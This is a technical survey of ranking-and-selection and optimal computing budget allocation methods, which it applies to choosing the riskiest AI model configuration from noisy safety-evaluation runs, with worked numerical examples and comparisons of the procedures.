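# Ranking-and-selection procedures and optimal computing budget allocation for finding the riskiest AI model or configuration

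## Choosing among candidates from noisy runs

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that deals with picking the best of a finite set of options when they can be measured only through noisy trials. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s to compare crops and drugs. Simulation engineers later adopted it for choosing among designs of factories, queues and communications networks, and machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem as best-arm identification. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), a well-known family of methods from simulation research, divides a limited number of trials among the options to make the final choice as reliable as possible. The problem also arises in AI safety testing, when an evaluator can run only a limited number of tests and wants to know which of many versions of a system is the most dangerous.

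### The problem and its parts

An evaluator compares k candidates, each of which might be a model, a checkpoint saved partway through training, or a model combined with a particular set of tools and instructions. Each candidate i has an unknown true value μᵢ, such as the probability that it completes a harmful task. A run is one evaluation of one candidate, and its result is X = μᵢ + ε, where ε is noise that averages out to zero over many runs. For yes-or-no outcomes, X is 1 or 0 and μᵢ is the long-run share of 1s. After the runs, the evaluator tries to pick the top candidate, the one with the highest μᵢ. The literature calls this candidate "the best", which here means the riskiest.

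Picking the top candidate requires only the right order at the top, which is easier to learn than accurate values. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, compare how quickly estimation error and the probability of a wrong pick shrink. With n runs per candidate, the error in each average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The probability of picking the wrong candidate falls exponentially in n, as long as extreme outcomes are rare enough. How fast it falls depends on the unknown outcome distributions, so an evaluator cannot simply look up how many runs are needed.

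Any procedure for this problem has three components, which Chick, Li and Hong (2026) set out separately in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*. An allocation rule determines which candidate gets the next run, a stopping rule determines when the runs end, and a selection rule uses the data to make the final pick, usually the candidate with the highest average. The separation matters because an idea that works well for one component can work badly for another. For example, looking only a short step ahead works well for allocation, but Chick and colleagues found that a stopping rule based on the same principle ended too early when runs were cheap.

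The problem has two standard forms. Under a fixed budget, the evaluator has a set number of runs and tries to make errors as rare as possible. Under fixed confidence (also called fixed precision), the evaluator sets an acceptable error level, say 5%, and tries to reach it with as few runs as possible. A safety team with a week of computing time before a release has a fixed-budget problem. A thousand runs may be ample or far too few, depending on how close together the candidates are. A team that must reach 95% confidence under a safety policy has a fixed-confidence problem, and it may need more runs than it expected.

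The usual way to measure selection error is by the probability of correct selection (PCS), the probability that the procedure picks the top candidate. PCS treats a near miss as a complete failure, which seems harsh if two candidates are almost equally risky. The more forgiving probability of good selection (PGS) is the probability that the procedure picks a candidate whose true value is within a stated distance δ of the top candidate's. Expected opportunity cost is the average shortfall in true value between the top candidate and the selected one, so it also reflects the size of mistakes.

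Chick and colleagues argue for a third class of procedures, alongside fixed budget and fixed confidence, that assigns a cost to each run and to a wrong selection, then minimises the expected total. This calculation determines both the budget and the error level. In their worked example, which compares one candidate of unknown value with a known standard, the best fixed number of runs is 207 when a run costs one unit and 594 when it costs an eighth of a unit. Letting the data determine when to stop reduces the average to about 119 runs when a run costs one unit, although the number varies a lot between repetitions (standard deviation 164).

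The acceptable error level should depend on what runs cost. In risk evaluation, though, someone would have to state the cost of overlooking the riskiest configuration in the same units as the computing bill. Few evaluators would want to defend such a number, so most will probably keep using a fixed budget or a fixed error level.

### From fertiliser to slot machines

Ranking and selection grew out of dissatisfaction with a standard test. Someone comparing several fertilisers would traditionally test the hypothesis that they all give the same yield. Milton and Rizvi call this often inadequate for finding the best fertiliser, since rejecting the hypothesis doesn't identify which one that is. Edward Paulson had already addressed the problem in a short article, *A Multiple Decision Procedure for Certain Problems in the Analysis of Variance* (1949). According to *History of Seeking Better Solutions,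 aka Simulation Optimization* (Fu and Henderson, 2017), Paulson suggested several kinds of guarantee an experimenter might want but did not show how to secure them with practical sampling rules. Robert Bechhofer in 1954 and Shanti Gupta in 1956 provided such rules and usually get the credit as the field's founders. Bechhofer's simplest procedure takes the same number of observations from every candidate and picks the one with the largest result. Gupta's approach returns a subset of candidates that probably contains the best.

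Crop and drug trials are slow, so the early procedures worked in a few large batches. According to Hong, Fan and Luo's *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2021), this changed in the 1990s, when computing power made simulated observations easy to generate and experimenters could look at each result before choosing the next run. Fu and Henderson write that simulation researchers had noticed Bechhofer's work as early as 1963, but for a long time the methods could handle only about ten candidates on a reasonable budget. Screening, which drops clearly inferior candidates early, helped lift that limit.

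Machine learning researchers came to the problem through the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. The gambler usually wants to earn as much as possible while learning the payouts. In best-arm identification, only the final choice of arm matters, which makes it the same problem as ranking and selection. Both literatures trace back to Bechhofer, but Fu and Henderson still saw little exchange between them in 2017.

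According to Hong and colleagues, simulation researchers typically assume normally distributed outcomes with unknown variance, while best-arm researchers assume outcomes that are bounded or sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution of some known spread. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Glynn and Juneja proved that if the candidates can come from a broad enough class of distributions with no upper limit, such as all light-tailed ones, then any procedure that keeps its error probability below a set level (under one half) in every case needs an infinite expected number of runs. This is because a tiny probability of an enormous outcome can raise a candidate's true average above its rival's, even though that outcome almost never appears in the data. The result holds even when the minimum gap between the top two candidates is known.

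This result matters little for yes-or-no tests, because their outcomes are bounded between 0 and 1. It should worry an evaluator who measures something with no fixed upper limit, such as the dollar damage an agent causes.

### Why AI evaluations have this form

Four checkpoints, five sets of tools and six system prompts make 120 configurations, so a budget of 1,000 runs gives each about eight. Testing one configuration per model would take fewer runs, but a model's setup can matter as much as the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same tasks under two scaffolds (the software that lets a model call tools and act on the results). It solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and 34.9% with the other.

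The researchers mainly wanted to measure how much an agent's score varies when nothing about the agent changes. They tested twelve configurations, combining three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). They ran each configuration ten times on all of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the answers. The runs totalled 60,000 task attempts and 25.58 billion tokens, or roughly 426,000 tokens per attempt. The two models they hosted themselves used about 3,500 hours of GPU time.

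Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation from pass to pass ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the spread, because rounding and the batching of requests still vary in the serving software. The resulting small differences grow as an attempt proceeds. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then worded the next step slightly differently. The attempt that went on to search a single file failed, while the one that searched the whole directory solved the task.

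Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many passes a comparison needs. For two agents whose scores have standard deviation σ and whose true scores differ by Δ, the number of passes per agent is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. They call each pass a "run", but it covers all 500 tasks, so these figures mean 4,500 and 18,000 task attempts per agent.

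Selection needs fewer runs than the power analysis suggests, because it only has to put the right candidate on top, whereas a significance test needs enough evidence to rule out a tie. Under the same assumptions, two agents 2 points apart come out in the wrong order about 17% of the time after one pass each, about 5% after three, and roughly 0.2% after nine. A single pass, which is what most published scores rest on, is therefore still a poor basis for selection. The 1.5 points also describe only repeated attempts at the same 500 tasks, and a fresh set of tasks would add more variation.

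The evaluator also has to define the true value before counting any runs. With one attempt per task on one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview scores 34.4% at its recommended temperature and Devstral-2 scores 35.4% at temperature 0. With five attempts and credit for any success, the gap widens, with scores of 52.9% and 60.3%. If a misuser could try again, the five-attempt figure is arguably the one to rank by.

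### Five configurations and a thousand runs

Suppose an evaluator has five agent configurations, A to E, which complete a harmful test task with true probabilities 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. The evaluator does not know these probabilities and has a budget of 1,000 runs to find the riskiest configuration, which is A. The obvious plan, Bechhofer's, is to give each configuration 200 runs and pick the one with the most completions.

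On average, A will complete the task 60 times and B 48 times. Whether 12 completions are a safe margin depends on the standard error, the typical distance between an observed average and the true value. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for A and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824 for B. Averaging 200 independent runs divides the variance by 200. The standard error is the square root of the result, which is 0.032 for A and 0.030 for B.

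The ranking depends on the difference between the two averages, and for independent runs the variances add:

√(0.21/200 + 0.1824/200) ≈ 0.044

The true gap of 0.06 is therefore only about 1.35 standard errors. An average of 200 runs closely follows a normal distribution, and a normal variable falls more than 1.35 standard deviations below its mean about 9% of the time, so B has about a 9% chance of ranking above A (counting half of the occasional exact ties). This calculation assumes that the noise is independent across configurations. Testing them all on the same items can cancel part of the noise.

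| Configuration | True probability | Standard error at 200 runs | Chance of ranking above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.032 | – |
| B | 0.24 | 0.030 | about 9% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.028 | about 1% |
| D | 0.12 | 0.023 | a few in a million |
| E | 0.05 | 0.015 | negligible |

Across all rivals, the PCS of this plan is about 91%. Its PGS depends on the tolerance. If the evaluator would accept any configuration within 0.07 of the top, B counts as a good pick and the PGS is above 99%. With a tolerance of 0.05, B no longer counts, and the PGS is the same as the PCS, about 91%.

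Reducing the chance of ranking B above A to 1% takes about 590 runs of each, or 2,950 in total if all five configurations get the same number. Going from 200 to 800 runs each halves the standard error of the difference, while the chance of ranking B above A falls from 9% to about 0.3%. This illustrates Glynn and Juneja's point that the order of the configurations becomes reliable faster than the estimates of their values.

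Equal allocation also uses 400 of the 1,000 runs on D and E, which were unlikely to be mistaken for A. If the evaluator gave those two 50 runs each and split the other 900 equally among A, B and C, the chance of ranking B above A would fall from 9% to about 5%. However, the evaluator cannot know before testing that D and E need fewer runs.

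## Procedures that guarantee a correct choice: the indifference zone

The 91% PCS in the example is calculated from the true probabilities, which a real evaluator does not know. A guarantee has to hold whatever those probabilities are. The oldest procedures in the field offer one if the evaluator first states the smallest difference that matters.

### Why near-ties rule out a simple guarantee

No procedure with a run limit set in advance can guarantee a high PCS for every possible set of true values. Suppose a procedure could pick the better of two candidates, A and B, at least 95% of the time. It would have to pick A at least 95% of the time when A is slightly better, and at most 5% of the time when B is slightly better. But with a set number of runs, the chance of picking A changes smoothly with the true values, so it cannot jump from 5% to 95% as the gap passes through zero. Hong and colleagues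 make the same argument in terms of hypothesis tests, where the probabilities of the two kinds of error add up to one at an exact tie and so cannot both be small.

Bechhofer removed the obstacle by asking the evaluator for a number δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. The guarantee then applies only if the top candidate leads every other candidate by at least δ. This lets the chance of picking A fall from 95% when A leads by δ to 5% when B leads by δ. The guarantee excludes cases in which another candidate is within δ of the top. These cases are called the indifference zone, because the evaluator supposedly doesn't mind which of the close candidates is picked. The remaining cases are called the preference zone.

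### Bechhofer's single batch

Bechhofer's equal-allocation procedure assumes normally distributed results with the same known variance σ² for all candidates. It chooses n, the number of runs per candidate, for the hardest case in the preference zone, in which every rival lies exactly δ below the top candidate. This case is called the slippage configuration or least favourable configuration. Moving a rival further down only lowers its chance of being selected, so an n that suffices here suffices throughout the preference zone.

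In the slippage configuration, the difference between a rival's average and the top candidate's has mean −δ and variance 2σ²/n. Dividing the noise in that difference by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable Zᵢ, and rival i overtakes the top candidate when

Zᵢ > δ√(n/(2σ²))

The selection is wrong if the largest of the k − 1 variables passes this threshold. They are correlated, with a coefficient of 1/2 for each pair, since the top candidate's noise enters all of them. Let α be the acceptable error probability and h the level that the largest Zᵢ stays below with probability 1 − α. Setting the threshold equal to h and solving for n gives

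n = 2h²σ²/δ²

rounded up to a whole number.

For the five configurations in the running example, an evaluator might choose a δ of 0.06 and a PCS of 95%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome never exceeds 0.25, so that value can replace the unknown σ². With five candidates, h is about 2.16, and the formula gives 2 × 2.16² × 0.25 / 0.06² ≈ 649 runs of each configuration. The total of 3,245 runs is more than three times the budget.

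Halving δ quadruples the number of runs. An evaluator who set δ at 0.001 to be nearly sure of staying out of the indifference zone would need about 2.3 million runs per configuration.

### Rinott's two stages

Evaluators rarely know the variances, and candidates seldom share one. Yosef Rinott's procedure of 1978 spends some of the runs on estimating them:

1. Run every candidate n₀ times and compute its sample variance Sᵢ².
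2. Set each candidate's total number of runs at Nᵢ = h²Sᵢ²/δ², rounded up, or at n₀ if that is larger.
3. Make the remaining Nᵢ − n₀ runs and pick the candidate with the highest average over both stages.

The constant h differs from Bechhofer's because it has to allow for error in the variance estimates. It solves

∫ [ ∫ Φ( h / √((n₀ − 1)(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(x) dx ]^(k−1) f(y) dy = 1 − α

where both integrals run from zero to infinity, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and f is the chi-square density with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. The variables x and y stand for the random errors in two candidates' variance estimates. People used to look h up in printed tables, but a computer now finds it quickly.

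With five candidates, 95% PCS and 50 first-stage runs, h is about 3.24. In the running example, the procedure then needs about 610 runs of A but only 140 of E, whose outcomes vary much less, and about 2,060 runs in total. Bechhofer's procedure needs 3,245, and the reduction comes entirely from replacing the variance bound of 0.25 with estimated variances.

According to *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026), a drawback of indifference-zone procedures is that they set no maximum number of runs in advance. This matters less for Rinott's procedure when outcomes are yes-or-no, because the variance of such outcomes has a ceiling. But yes-or-no outcomes cause a different problem when the harmful behaviour is rare. A configuration with a true probability of 0.05 has a 36% chance of producing no completions in a first stage of 20 runs,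 in which case its estimated variance is zero and the procedure never runs it again. The first stage therefore needs to be fairly long.

### Dropping candidates along the way

Neither procedure looks at the averages until the end. Paulson published a sequential alternative in 1964. It runs all surviving candidates in turn and drops one as soon as it falls far enough behind another. For candidates j and i, the procedure follows the running sum of the differences between their results, which equals n(X̄ⱼ − X̄ᵢ) after n runs of each. It drops j once this sum falls to −a + λn, where λ is a number between 0 and δ and

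a = ln((k − 1)/α) × σ²/(δ − λ)

The margin a − λn shrinks as runs accumulate, so the upper and lower limits form a triangle when plotted against n. A comparison ends when the sum leaves the triangle.

Paulson assumed a known common variance. Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson removed that assumption in 2001, and their procedure became the standard sequential method in simulation. It begins with n₀ runs of every candidate. For each pair, it computes S²ⱼᵢ, the sample variance of the differences between their matched runs. (Working with differences also lets it benefit from testing both candidates on the same items.) Two constants depend on the error level, the number of candidates and n₀:

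η = ½[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1] and h² = 2η(n₀ − 1)

After n runs of each survivor, candidate j stays in only if its average is no more than W below that of any other survivor i, where

W = (δ/2n)(h²S²ⱼᵢ/δ² − n)

or zero if this is negative. Each survivor then gets one more run, and the check repeats until one candidate remains.

In the running example, n₀ = 50 gives an h² of about 7.96. If we set the variance of the A–B differences to its true value of 0.392, the procedure would drop B after 50 runs only if B trailed A by at least 49 percentage points. After 200 runs, a gap of 10 points would be enough. The required gap reaches zero after 868 runs, and the procedure then drops whichever of the two is behind.

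An approximation in Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016), *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best*, gives the average number of runs this takes. It treats the running sum as a straight line with slope equal to the true gap and finds where the line crosses the limit. In the example, E is eliminated after about 61 runs, D after 100, C after 189 and B after 289. The total, including A's runs, is roughly 930, which is within the budget and less than a third of Bechhofer's figure. Hong and Nelson (2005) also note that sequential elimination takes fewer runs on average than two-stage procedures such as Rinott's. But 930 is an average, and if A and B stay close, they could take up to 868 runs each, so an evaluator with exactly 1,000 runs cannot count on finishing.

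### Why the procedures do more than they promise

Indifference-zone procedures usually deliver a higher PCS than the evaluator asked for, which uses more runs than necessary. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier, 2015) lists three causes and ranks them using earlier work by Wang and Kim.

The largest source of extra sampling is the worst case the procedure must guard against, in which every rival sits exactly δ below the top. Real rivals rarely all do, and in the running example only B is that close. No procedure can avoid all of this extra sampling and still keep its guarantee across the whole preference zone, but sequential procedures avoid some of it by dropping distant rivals early.

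The Bonferroni inequality bounds the chance of at least one error by the sum of the errors' separate chances. Paulson's and Kim and Nelson's procedures use it to divide the 5% error among four comparisons, at 1.25% each. This ignores the overlap between errors. If A has an unlucky series of runs, several rivals may pass it at once, and the sum counts that event several times. The waste is modest with five candidates, where using Bonferroni in Bechhofer's formula would raise the 649 runs to 698, but it grows with the number of candidates.

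Overshoot contributes least. The proofs treat the running sum as a continuous path that stops exactly at the limit. But real runs arrive one at a time, so the sum usually jumps past the limit, and the final evidence is slightly stronger than necessary.

Frazier (2014), in *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection*, gets rid of the Bonferroni loss. The procedure, called BIZ for "Bayes-inspired indifference zone", gives each surviving candidate a score. With a common known variance the score is

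qᵢ = exp(δTᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(δTⱼ/σ²)

where Tᵢ is the sum of candidate i's results. This is the probability that i is the top candidate if the slippage configuration holds and every candidate was equally likely to be on top beforehand. With δ at 0.06 and σ² at 0.25, each extra completion multiplies a configuration's odds by 1.27, so a lead of 12 completions makes A about 18 times as probable as B.

BIZ stops when the highest score reaches a target P, which starts at the guaranteed PCS, P*. It drops any candidate whose score falls to c = 1 − (P*)^(1/(k−1)) or below (about 0.013 for five candidates at 95%). After dropping a candidate with score q, it raises the target from P to P/(1 − q). The chance of never dropping the top candidate and the chance of then choosing it correctly multiply to P*, so BIZ doesn't need to sum separate error bounds. In continuous time, the worst-case PCS equals P* exactly.

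In Frazier's experiments, BIZ needed significantly fewer runs than the Kim–Nelson procedure, especially in the largest test, with 16,384 candidates. The original proof for separate runs requires normal results and known variances that are equal or whole-number multiples of one another. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier extended the proof to other distributions and unequal variances for a slightly modified version of BIZ, but their result still requires known variances and holds only in the limit as δ goes to zero. In *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (2021), Dieker and Kim avoid Bonferroni differently. They track all surviving candidates together and act when the candidates' joint path leaves a sphere. They could not prove a PCS guarantee across the stages, so their procedure remains a heuristic.

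### Doing without delta

An evaluator has to choose δ without knowing the true gap, and the choice largely determines how many samples are needed. Fan and colleagues designed a procedure that requires the evaluator to choose only the error level. The running sum of the differences between two candidates grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, if the candidates differ, but in the long run stays within a multiple of √(n log log n) if they are equal. If a limit grows faster than √(n log log n) but slower than n, the sum will therefore eventually cross it when the candidates differ, and will probably never cross it when they are equal.

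The version they tested measures progress by t = n/S²ⱼᵢ and drops candidate j when t(X̄ⱼ − X̄ᵢ) falls to −g(t) or below, where

g(t) = √([c + ln(t + 1)](t + 1)) and c = −2 ln(2α/(k − 1))

This is consistent with the argument about near-ties because the procedure has no limit on its number of runs. It continues longer when the gap is smaller, and it may never stop at an exact tie.

Fan and colleagues compared the new procedure with KN++, a version of the Kim–Nelson procedure that keeps updating its variance estimates. For two candidates, KN++ needs about a fifth as many runs as the new procedure if δ equals the true gap, but the new procedure needs fewer once the gap exceeds about five times δ. With more candidates, this crossover happens at a smaller ratio of gap to δ, because many candidates are far below the best. In a test with 20 candidates spaced 0.5 apart, the new procedure took 2,816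 runs on average, while KN++ took 1,371 with δ at 0.5, 3,247 with δ at 0.25 and 14,700 with δ at 0.0625. When δ was four times the true gap, KN++ finished after only 264 runs but picked the right candidate 70% of the time, against a target of 95%.

The same approximation as before gives these averages for the running example at 95% PCS. The single-batch and two-stage figures come from their formulas.

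| Procedure | δ | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer | 0.06 | 649 | 649 | 649 | 649 | 649 | 3,245 |
| Rinott | 0.06 | 610 | 530 | 470 | 310 | 140 | 2,060 |
| Kim–Nelson | 0.06 | 289 | 289 | 189 | 100 | 61 | 930 |
| Kim–Nelson | 0.01 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 680 | 400 | 7,300 |
| Indifference-zone-free | none | 1,720 | 1,720 | 540 | 130 | 50 | 4,160 |

The 930 is low largely because δ happens to equal the true gap between A and B. A cautious evaluator who set δ at 0.01 would use more runs than the procedure that needs no δ.

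*Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection* (Wang, Wan and Chen, 2023) combines the two improvements. Its procedure tests, for each candidate, the hypothesis that it is the top one, and drops the candidate when a likelihood ratio for that hypothesis falls below α. Only one of these hypotheses is true, and an error occurs only if that one is rejected, so the whole 5% error allowance can be applied to it. Specifying δ speeds the procedure up but is optional. In the same 20-candidate test, it took 490 runs with δ set to the true gap and 1,156 without any δ, against 1,371 for KN++ and 2,816 for the procedure of Fan and colleagues. The comparison slightly favors the new procedure, which was given the variances while the other two had to estimate them. A variant that estimates the variances also outperformed both in a separate test.

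### What happens inside the zone

A PCS guarantee for the preference zone doesn't cover what a procedure does when two candidates are close. Close candidates are probably common in AI evaluation, where many configurations differ only in the wording of a system prompt. *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) shows that having several good candidates doesn't necessarily make a good choice easier.

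The counterexample is a procedure designed to choose badly when the top two candidates are close. It takes somewhat more runs than Bechhofer's and selects the leader if its average beats the runner-up's by a set margin. Otherwise, it picks at random from the candidates other than those two. When the top candidate's true lead is δ, the averages usually differ by more than the margin, and the procedure meets its PCS guarantee. But suppose A and B both had a true probability of 0.30 and the other three had 0.05. With the smallest margin the construction allows for five candidates, the top two averages would be too close about 80% of the time, and the procedure would then select one of the three safest configurations.

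Nobody would use that procedure, but it shows that a PGS guarantee needs its own proof. Eckman and Henderson's tutorial *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (2018) gives a short proof for procedures that sample every candidate independently and drop none of them early. The proof starts with any set of true values and lowers every other candidate within δ of the top one until it lies exactly δ below. The new set is in the preference zone, so the top candidate beats all the others there with probability at least 1 − α, including those that were already bad. The averages of the top candidate and the bad ones have the same distribution in both sets, so the top candidate also beats all the bad ones with probability at least 1 − α in the original set. Whenever it does, the procedure selects either the top candidate or another good one.

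The proof requires that changing one candidate's true value not affect the other candidates' averages. Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures meet this condition. Procedures that drop candidates early generally don't, because changing one candidate's value alters how long the others stay in the comparison. For these procedures, Eckman and Henderson give an alternative condition, due to Anthony Hayter, that raising one candidate's true value never increases another's chance of selection.

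Even that plausible condition can fail. In an example of Hayter's, a procedure tests A, B and C (in descending order of true value), keeps the two with the highest averages and then tests those two at great length. A wins unless both B and C finish ahead of it in the first round, in which case B wins the second. Raising C's true value makes that outcome more likely, and so increases B's chance of being selected.

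Eckman and Henderson found that the published proof of good selection for the Kim–Nelson procedure is incorrect, and in 2018 they listed good selection as an open question for both that procedure and Paulson's. They also suspect that many procedures without a proof guarantee good selection anyway, "simply by not behaving bizarrely". Relying on that seems reasonable for routine comparisons, but an evaluator who has to defend a stated confidence level can choose a procedure designed to guarantee PGS. *Fully Sequential Ranking and Selection Procedures with PAC Guarantee* (Zhong and Hong, 2018) modifies Paulson's procedure to do so. (PAC, "probably approximately correct", is the machine-learning term for good selection.) *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection* (Ma and Henderson, 2017) presents a procedure that eliminates no candidates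 and updates upper and lower confidence limits for each. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit minus δ.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a procedure can guarantee PGS without assuming normality. Eckman and Henderson's tutorial describes a simple one from the bandit literature that runs each candidate (2/δ²) ln(2k/α) times and picks the one with the highest average. In the running example, this is 2,944 runs per configuration, about four and a half times as many as Bechhofer's procedure requires. Few evaluators would do that many extra runs to avoid a normal approximation that is already close at several hundred runs, unless the true probabilities are very near 0 or 1.

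### What a fixed budget buys

A team with 1,000 runs cannot demand 95% and a δ of 0.06 from Bechhofer's procedure, but it can use the formula in reverse. Chick and colleagues point out that in Bechhofer's setting each total number of runs corresponds to exactly one error level. With 200 runs per configuration and the variance bound of 0.25,

h = δ√(n/(2σ²)) = 0.06 × √(200/0.5) = 1.2

The largest of the four correlated normal variables stays below 1.2 with a probability of about 71%. The budget therefore guarantees a PCS of 71% for gaps of at least 0.06. The actual PCS in the example is about 91%, because C, D and E are further from the top than the worst case assumes and all the variances are below 0.25. The evaluator can't claim the 91% in advance, since it depends on the true values.

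Alternatively, the evaluator can hold the confidence at 95% and solve for δ, which gives 2.16 × √(0.5/200) ≈ 0.108. Since Bechhofer's procedure also guarantees good selection, the evaluator can state before testing that, with 95% confidence, the chosen configuration will be within 10.8 percentage points of the riskiest one, and can judge whether that tolerance is too wide for the decision.

Sequential elimination can also yield a useful result when the budget runs out early. Fan and colleagues prove that at any moment before their procedure ends, the surviving set contains the top candidate with the promised probability. On an average path through the running example, the procedure would drop E after about 50 runs per configuration and D after about 130. When the budget ran out, A, B and C would remain, with about 270 runs each. The evaluator would have 95% confidence that the riskiest configuration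 is among those three. The evaluator could still pick the leader from them, but the 95% would not apply to that choice.

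## Dividing a fixed budget: the OCBA rule and error decay rates

An evaluator with a fixed budget of 1,000 runs can only choose how to divide them among the candidates. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) uses a formula that gives more runs to noisy candidates and those close to the leader. Chun-Hung Chen introduced the method in the mid-1990s and developed it further with colleagues. Before the closed-form formula appeared in 2000, an early version searched for the best division numerically, by steepest descent. Chen, Yuan and colleagues report that this version was significantly faster than two-stage procedures such as Rinott's.

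### Deriving the rule

PCS has no simple formula for three or more candidates, because the top candidate has to beat all its rivals at once. OCBA therefore maximises a lower bound, using the same Bonferroni inequality as the Paulson and Kim–Nelson procedures:

PCS ≥ 1 − Σᵢ P(X̄ᵢ ≥ X̄_b)

Here b is the top candidate and the sum runs over its rivals. Let dᵢ be the true gap μ_b − μᵢ and Nᵢ the number of runs of candidate i. If outcomes are normal and independent, rival i overtakes the top candidate with probability Φ(−dᵢ/sᵢ), where

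sᵢ² = σ_b²/N_b + σᵢ²/Nᵢ

At the best division of the budget, one more run must lower the summed errors by the same amount, λ, whichever candidate gets it. Otherwise, moving a run from one candidate to another would help. For rival i the reduction is Fᵢσᵢ²/Nᵢ², where Fᵢ = φ(dᵢ/sᵢ) × dᵢ/(2sᵢ³) and φ is the standard normal density. An extra run of the leader improves every comparison at once, so it lowers the sum by (ΣFᵢ)σ_b²/N_b². The rivals' conditions give Fᵢ = λNᵢ²/σᵢ². Substituting this into the leader's condition cancels λ and leaves

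N_b = σ_b √(Σᵢ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²)

This is the square-root rule for the leader. For example, if four rivals are equally close to the leader and all five are equally noisy, the leader gets twice as many runs as each rival.

Dividing the remaining runs among the rivals takes a further approximation. Suppose the leader has so many runs that its own noise is negligible, which makes sᵢ² roughly σᵢ²/Nᵢ. The benefit of one more run of rival i is then proportional to

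exp(−dᵢ²Nᵢ/(2σᵢ²)) × dᵢ/(σᵢ√Nᵢ)

With a large budget the exponential outweighs the other factor, so the benefits can match only if the exponents are nearly equal. That gives the second half of the rule:

Nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ²/dᵢ²

Halving a rival's gap to the leader quadruples its runs, and so does doubling its standard deviation.

Zhang (2013), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Simulation Based Optimization and Complex Decision Making*, lists a large budget and normal outcomes as the usual assumptions. The derivation also requires independent runs, true values that the evaluator doesn't have, and far more runs for the leading configuration than for any other. This last condition often fails. If one configuration is much closer to the leading one than the others are, the square-root rule gives those two about the same number of runs.

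The bound is also weak when runs are scarce. With five runs of each configuration in the running example, the pairwise errors sum to 1.14, so the lower bound on PCS is −0.14. Jin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation via Sampling Based Unbiased Approximation*, replaced the bound with a direct simulation estimate of PCS. In tests with 5 and 10 candidates, their version did better than OCBA when both added one run at a time, and the advantage was larger with a first batch of two runs per candidate than with one of five.

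### The rule applied to five configurations

In the running example, dividing each rival's variance by its squared gap gives weights of 50.7 for B, 16.0 for C, 3.3 for D and 0.8 for E. The square-root rule gives A a weight of 57.6. Scaled to a budget of 1,000 runs, these weights allocate about 449 runs to A, 395 to B, 125 to C, 25 to D and 6 to E.

Under equal allocation, the four pairwise errors sum to about 9.8%, nearly all of it from B. Under the normal approximation, OCBA cuts the sum to about 4.0%, with 2.5% from B, 0.8% from C, 0.4% from D and 0.3% from E.

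The last of those figures is far too low. The average of six runs of E can only be 0, 0.17, 0.33 and so on, which a normal curve approximates poorly. Two completions out of six put E at 0.33, which is usually above A's average. Under the binomial distribution, E has about a 3.1% chance of outranking A, ten times the normal figure, even though E is the safest of the five configurations. D's error is 0.9%, about double the approximation. The errors sum to about 7.4%, which is still lower than under equal allocation, but by much less than the formula suggests.

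A small change in the allocation, to 420, 365, 145, 45 and 25 runs, brings the binomial sum down to about 3.8%. Most of OCBA's benefit comes from giving D and E fewer runs, and 25 runs are enough to rule out E as the riskiest.

Runs of different candidates may also differ in cost, for instance when one agent configuration takes many more steps per task. If a run of candidate i costs cᵢ, the best division equalises the error reduction per unit of cost. The leader's rule becomes

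N_b = σ_b √(Σᵢ (cᵢ/c_b) Nᵢ²/σᵢ²)

The ratios among the rivals stay the same because cost enters outside the exponential, where it has no effect at large budgets. If a run of A cost four units and every other run cost one, a budget of 1,000 units would buy about 155 runs of A, 273 of B, 86 of C, 18 of D and 4 of E. That would make the approximation that the leader's noise is negligible even harder to defend.

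### The sequential version

All these figures use the true probabilities. In practice, OCBA estimates them as it goes. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, set out the standard algorithm:

1. Run every candidate N₀ times and compute its average and sample variance.
2. Release a further Δ runs, treat the candidate with the highest average as the leader, and put the estimates into the OCBA formulas to get a target for each candidate.
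3. Run each candidate that is below its target until it reaches it. Candidates above their targets get nothing, since the evaluator can't take runs back.
4. Update the estimates and repeat from step 2 until the budget is gone, then select the candidate with the highest average.

The usual advice is to set N₀ between 5 and 20. A small first batch leaves more of the budget to allocate well, and later rounds should correct errors in its estimates.

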